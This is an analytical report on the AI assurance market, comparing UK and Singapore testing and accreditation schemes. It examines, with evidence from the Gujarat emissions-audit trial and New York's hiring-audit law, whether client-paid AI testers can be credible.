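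DSIT gave NPL, the UK's national measurement institute, a contract worth £10.5 million before VAT to run the Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 to March 2030. It awarded the contract without competition because, for technical reasons, it saw no reasonable alternative supplier. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official notice of the award, does not say whether the money comes out of the £11 million fund, though NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. If it does, only about £500,000 before VAT is left for everyone else, and with VAT the contract costs more than the whole fund. None of these sources names a testing company that has received a grant.

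The centre could still be useful to testers. Its job includes researching how to measure AI performance and helping companies validate new assurance tools. In the autumn it asked for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first, according to Crick (2026) in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*.

One candidate for standardisation is how testers report uncertainty. If one agent answers 98 out of 100 test questions correctly and another answers 96, a bank might buy the first, although chance alone could easily explain the difference. An agreed way of reporting margins of error would make reports from different testers easier to compare.

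### How large is the UK market?

DSIT estimates that the UK market had 524 companies and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what a company produces minus the goods and services it buys to produce it, so the figure is not total sales. The market employs about 12,500 people. The average company would therefore have about 24 people working on assurance, and its share of the gross value added would be just under £2 million a year.

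That average is a poor guide to firms like Resaro, because DSIT's original market study, from November 2024, classed only 84 of the 524 firms as specialists in AI assurance. The others provide it alongside other business. The roadmap also refers to 161 "UK-based assurance firms" without explaining how they relate to the 524, and says that third-party providers make up a relatively small part of the market. The £1.01 billion is therefore not a measure of how much British companies pay outsiders to test their AI.

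The projections are even less solid. The 2024 study suggested the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later the roadmap gave £18.8 billion for the same year, nearly three times as much, without mentioning the earlier number. Both start from £1.01 billion in 2024, so they differ only in the growth they assume. The first requires about 18.5 per cent a year and the second about 30.5 per cent.

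The higher figure also depends on the UK addressing the barriers to widespread AI adoption, with assurance growing as far more companies use AI. But a company that adopts more AI could have its own engineers check it, perhaps using software bought from Resaro, instead of commissioning a third-party test. The projection does not show how much of the £18.8 billion would go to independent testers, or how much of the growth would result from the roadmap.

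People are already mixing up these numbers. BCS's announcement of the consortium gives £18.8 billion, but a techUK director quoted on the same page expects the market to grow six-fold, which fits the old projection. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) dates the nearly £20 billion figure to 2030, five years too early.

### Who will pay for the tests?

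Most of the UK's actions aim to improve supply through better-trained people, better access to information and better tools. The government seems to expect customers to follow once they trust the service. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) argues that this is already happening, with investors asking for assurance evidence, insurers considering it and procurement teams writing AI governance into contracts. This is plausible, but techUK represents companies that sell assurance, and it gives no figures for how often this leads to a paid third-party test.

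The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) had warned that demand was uncertain and called for a three-year plan to introduce mandatory assurance standards. Such standards would create customers, but they would also force companies to buy tests before anyone had agreed what a good test was, which could produce many cheap reports. The roadmap did not propose mandatory standards.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest using public contracts instead. The AI Security Institute would help to set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, UKAS would certify firms that met them, and the government would have a list of suppliers to buy from. They acknowledge that this would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit. Their plan is probably the most practical of the British proposals, because the state can decide what it buys without a new law. But it requires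 a way of approving firms, which DSIT postponed.

Singapore helps testers find customers more directly. Its pilot paired testers with deployers, and AI TAP offers accredited firms introductions to organisations looking for a tester. The government is also a customer, since GovTech had Resaro audit its testimonial writer. However, AI TAP does not oblige any company to commission a test. The first accreditations are less than two months old, so it is too early to know whether they bring in work.

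Singapore's approach is more useful to a buyer who needs a tester now. Singapore has published methods and named five firms, while the UK has a consortium that is due to finish its first tasks in 2027. The UK's slower approach may have an advantage in exports, because other countries recognise certificates from UKAS-accredited bodies under an international agreement. A firm accredited under AI TAP may have to explain to a foreign customer what the accreditation means.

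AI TAP puts Resaro on the same short list as PwC Singapore for no fee. Resaro is a small company that needs the introduction much more than PwC does, and a few extra clients would noticeably increase its workload.

The British approach is less convenient for a small firm because a professional certificate belongs to the employee, who can take it to a competitor. PwC could replace two certified testers fairly easily, while Resaro might have to turn down work until it had hired or trained others. But a recognised qualification would also make it easier to hire people who didn't need months of in-house training. DSIT's decision to postpone process certification also spares small firms an approval process that could be long and expensive.

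NPL's centre could affect Resaro more than the certificates do. Common measurement methods would save a small company like Resaro some of the cost of developing its own. Buyers could also compare Resaro's A-to-E grades with results from those methods, and Resaro would have to explain any disagreement.

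## Can a tester paid by its client give a credible check?

Accreditation can show that a tester is competent, but the client still chooses and pays the tester and agrees on what it will examine. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines an assessor that has a contract with the organisation it assesses as second-party, and reserves "third-party" for assessors without one. By that definition, Resaro's test of the police-statistics chatbot was second-party, as is most of the assurance sold in this market.

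### Why pay an outsider at all?

A vendor selling a customer service agent to a bank knows where the agent failed during development, while the bank has seen only a demonstration and a brochure. Resaro's *Five Flows That Make AI Assurance Work* treats the handover from vendor to buyer as a critical weak point because buyers often cannot verify vendors' claims about quality.

The bank could run its own tests, but it may not employ anyone who knows how to attack a language model or design a fair sample of questions. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* gives both this lack of expertise and impartiality as reasons to use an outside tester. If the same tester puts the same questions to three vendors' agents, the bank can also compare the results, which it could not do with the vendors' own figures. An insurer could use the same report to set a premium.

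Resaro sells the service that these arguments recommend. It joined Partnership on AI in October 2025, and Resaro's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* presents the series of reports as a collaboration between the two. The bank's lack of knowledge is a real problem, even though Resaro benefits from pointing it out. But the argument supports outside evidence in general, and Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* includes academics and civil-society researchers as possible assessors alongside firms that charge a fee. Whether the evidence is still good when the vendor pays for it is a separate question.

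### Choosing and paying the assessor

A client that can choose its assessor can avoid a strict one. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence of this from other industries. Car owners who pick their own inspectors tend to pick lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed them. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before.

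By then, some AI companies had also influenced how they were audited. Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. HireVue, another hiring-software company, controlled the scope of an audit by the consultancy ORCAA and handled the publicity about the results.

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been obliged to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 of these plants, most of them textile factories. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

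- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more.

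Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to do this. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), presumably because they expected the regulator to see true figures. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two, those under the new terms were more honest. This matters for schemes like Singapore's because Gujarat already had something like accreditation. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, required relevant degrees, limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and could strike off auditors for false reports. Those rules selected qualified auditors but gave them little reason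 to report bad results.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so their trial cannot show which of them improved auditors' accuracy. Raji and colleagues nonetheless cite a trial of this kind as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the audited firm does not pay them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor who wants repeat business still gains from a reputation for leniency, even if someone rechecks the readings.

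Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. One important difference in AI is that some clients need accurate results for themselves. The Gujarati plants needed a report for the regulator and had little use for the truth. The interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg had good reason to want a strict test, because it would have been embarrassed if its chatbot had invented crime figures before an election. A vendor that commissions a report to show to a bank is much closer to the Gujarati plants.

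The other difference is that an AI tester can help a client without falsifying anything, by choosing easier questions, which makes AI testing harder to police. With a chimney, a second engineer can repeat the measurement with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. The 80 per cent figure therefore cannot be used to predict what similar reforms would do for AI, although AI testers face the same incentive.

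A commercial tester's reputation can keep it honest, because its reports are worth little once buyers stop believing them, but only if buyers find out about bad reports and care. In Gujarat, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, but the market carried on because the law required a report. An AI tester's reputation would probably protect a bank better, because a bank loses money when it relies on a bad report. But the bank would need to trace a failure to something the tester should have caught.

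### What the client lets the assessor see

An assessor also depends on its client for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence at the companies that build the most capable models. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, on terms that are rarely public. Developers can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, which may mean softening a conclusion. Some of the paper's contributors work for evaluators or firms with a stake in this market, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they know the problem first-hand but could also gain if it were solved.

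Experience in older industries shows that inspectors can miss problems when a client manages what they see. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis which found that PwC's factory audits missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. A study of 205 hospitals in England found that patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods.

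A vendor that wants to sell to a bank is less able to refuse testing than a frontier developer is. If the vendor refuses, the bank can buy from someone else, whereas a developer with hundreds of millions of users can manage without any particular evaluator's approval. Testing an application also requires less access, since Resaro can use the programming interface to measure how often an agent quotes the wrong fee, without seeing how the underlying model was trained.

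This answers only part of the objection. Resaro relies on the client for a description of the system and some of the initial test data, and a client could leave out its most awkward cases. The vendor may also be unable to let Resaro inspect the language model inside its product, because another company owns the model.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state in their reports how far they had to take the company's word. Their scale has four levels, and the first is the best of current practice. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but they say the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. They designed the scale for frontier developers, but a simpler version would suit an ordinary test report. The bank would benefit from knowing whether Resaro wrote the test questions or received them from the vendor.

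### New York's narrow audits

Even an honest tester with full access has to decide what counts as a good result, and the field has not settled this. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who agreed on the general purpose of assurance but not on its core methods or on when to use the word "audit".

New York City tried to solve part of this problem with Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain a bias audit and publish the results. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, these audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender, meaning how the tool's results differ between those groups. A tool that picked applicants at random would probably pass, since it would choose each group at about the same rate. A tool that rejected everyone over 50 might also pass, because the audits don't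 test for age bias.

Enforcement has also been poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the responsible city department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, where the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department's reviews of the bias audits themselves were inadequate, and that it has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

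These figures measure employers' compliance, not the quality of the auditors' work. They show that a legal duty to commission and publish audits achieves little if nobody checks whether employers comply.

A narrow result can also mislead even when no one breaks the rules. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised that its software was completely accurate for all demographic groups when tested with a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address the main controversy about the company, which was how it had obtained its pictures of faces.

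A narrow scope is not necessarily a fault. Raji and colleagues recommend precise questions, such as whether an advertising system breaks a particular provision of housing law, over a general inquiry into whether it is biased. Someone else can check the answer to a precise question. The narrow scope becomes a problem when the vendor shortens the answer to "independently tested" on its website. A tester can limit this by stating what it left out next to the result and, as Resaro does with its grades, by reporting results separately rather than as one combined mark.

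### An accord that calls for independent auditors

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the steps should later become law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

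Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a large gap because it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. On her reading, a developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to assess them and still say it had kept its promise. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before work begins, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality review.

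Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who qualifies would favour her firm over unaccredited rivals. The article also praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, and Schellman audits against AIUC's standard. Her criticism is still sound, because Brundage and colleagues had published a fairly detailed account of auditor independence eight months earlier, and the companies could at least have started from that.

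### What could make client-paid tests more credible?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt because a tester can start on its own. A report could state who paid, who set the scope, what else the client buys from the tester and whether the client saw a draft. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. They would also standardise contract terms, to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period when people move between AI companies and audit firms. Disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest, however. The bank would learn that the tester had a reason to be lenient, but it still would not know whether the tester had acted on it.

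Assigning an assessor removes the conflict more directly, but someone needs the power to impose one. In Gujarat the regulator could require plants to accept the auditor they were given, but a company that tests its chatbot voluntarily could cancel the test if it disliked the assigned firm. Assignment also has to take expertise into account, since a random draw might send a chatbot specialist to examine medical images. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence for rotating assessors, because an assessor who stays with a client learns more about its systems but may also become friendlier.

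The money could come from insurers, an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or the businesses that use the system. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care most about losses they might have to cover, so they could overlook harm to people who never make a claim. Raji and colleagues see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Their caution seems right if only the source of payment changes, but the full Gujarat package is worth trying in AI, perhaps in public procurement, where the government can set the terms.

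Rules on access would help assessors whose clients have little reason to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. But the agreement may stop the auditor from telling the public what it found. As a compromise, they propose publishing a summary or redacted version of the report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. They also want legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith.

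Finally, someone can oversee the testers. Partnership on AI recommends peer review, public registers, channels for complaints and whistleblowers, published disciplinary decisions and, once insurers offer it, compulsory indemnity insurance. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. Raji and colleagues cite some evidence for this model, a study in which financial auditors whom the board could inspect did better work than those it could not.

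However, discipline requires agreement on what counts as bad work. A board can strike off an accountant for ignoring an accounting standard, but it would struggle to discipline an AI tester for asking 300 questions when another firm would have asked 3,000. Groves and colleagues found support for accreditation and certification among their interviewees, but also doubts that these would make practice consistent enough to improve it.

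The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, requires firms that certify AI management systems to have an impartiality policy, manage conflicts of interest, and keep commercial and financial pressure from compromising their work. These rules cover only management system certification, so they don't apply to Resaro's test reports.

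### Resaro's own conflicts

Resaro sells both testing software and assessments by its own engineers. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that financial auditors did worse work when their clients were willing to buy other services from them. However, another study found no such effect on expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

Suppose the vendor of the bank's agent subscribes to Resaro's platform and then commissions an assessment. Resaro might lose the subscription if its report were harsh. Even if Resaro's staff ignored the money, an assessor who reused the platform's tests would find little wrong, because the vendor's engineers would already have adjusted the agent until it passed them. Resaro could reduce this second risk by writing new test cases for the assessment and keeping them from the vendor until the work was over.

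Resaro also has close ties to the body that accredited it, the AI Verify Foundation, of which it is a founding and premier member. It has contributed testing algorithms to the foundation's AI Verify toolkit and was a design partner for Project Moonshot, the foundation's open-source tool for testing language models. The foundation's executive director, Shameek Kundu, has called Resaro "a fantastic source of insights". The Singapore state is also involved on several sides. It owns Temasek, which founded Resaro, and one of its agencies, IMDA, owns the foundation. Another agency, GovTech, has been a Resaro client.

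Such overlaps are common in a young field, where the few people who can build the tests often sell them too. The foundation accredited three of Resaro's direct competitors on the same day, so it did not single Resaro out. A bank that cares about independence as well as competence should ask the foundation how it handles applications from its own members.

Some safeguards are already public. Outsiders can check the method of the Appraiser audit and run Resaro's open-source tests, and Resaro discloses its membership of the foundation. But outsiders have to trust the conclusions about FinMate and the police-statistics chatbot, because the scores are unpublished.

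None of this shows that Resaro has ever softened a finding. The Appraiser audit is some evidence that it hasn't, because the testers reported that the software had invented qualities for some students. Testers anxious to please GovTech might have left that out.

A bank that receives a Resaro report from a vendor can ask who chose the tests, whether the vendor could have kept an unfavorable report secret, what else the vendor buys from Resaro, and what Resaro's conflict-of-interest policy requires in that case. The bank could also adapt a method from the Gujarat trial and pay another tester to repeat a random fifth of the test cases. This should be cheaper than a second full assessment if the vendor keeps the tested version of the agent available.
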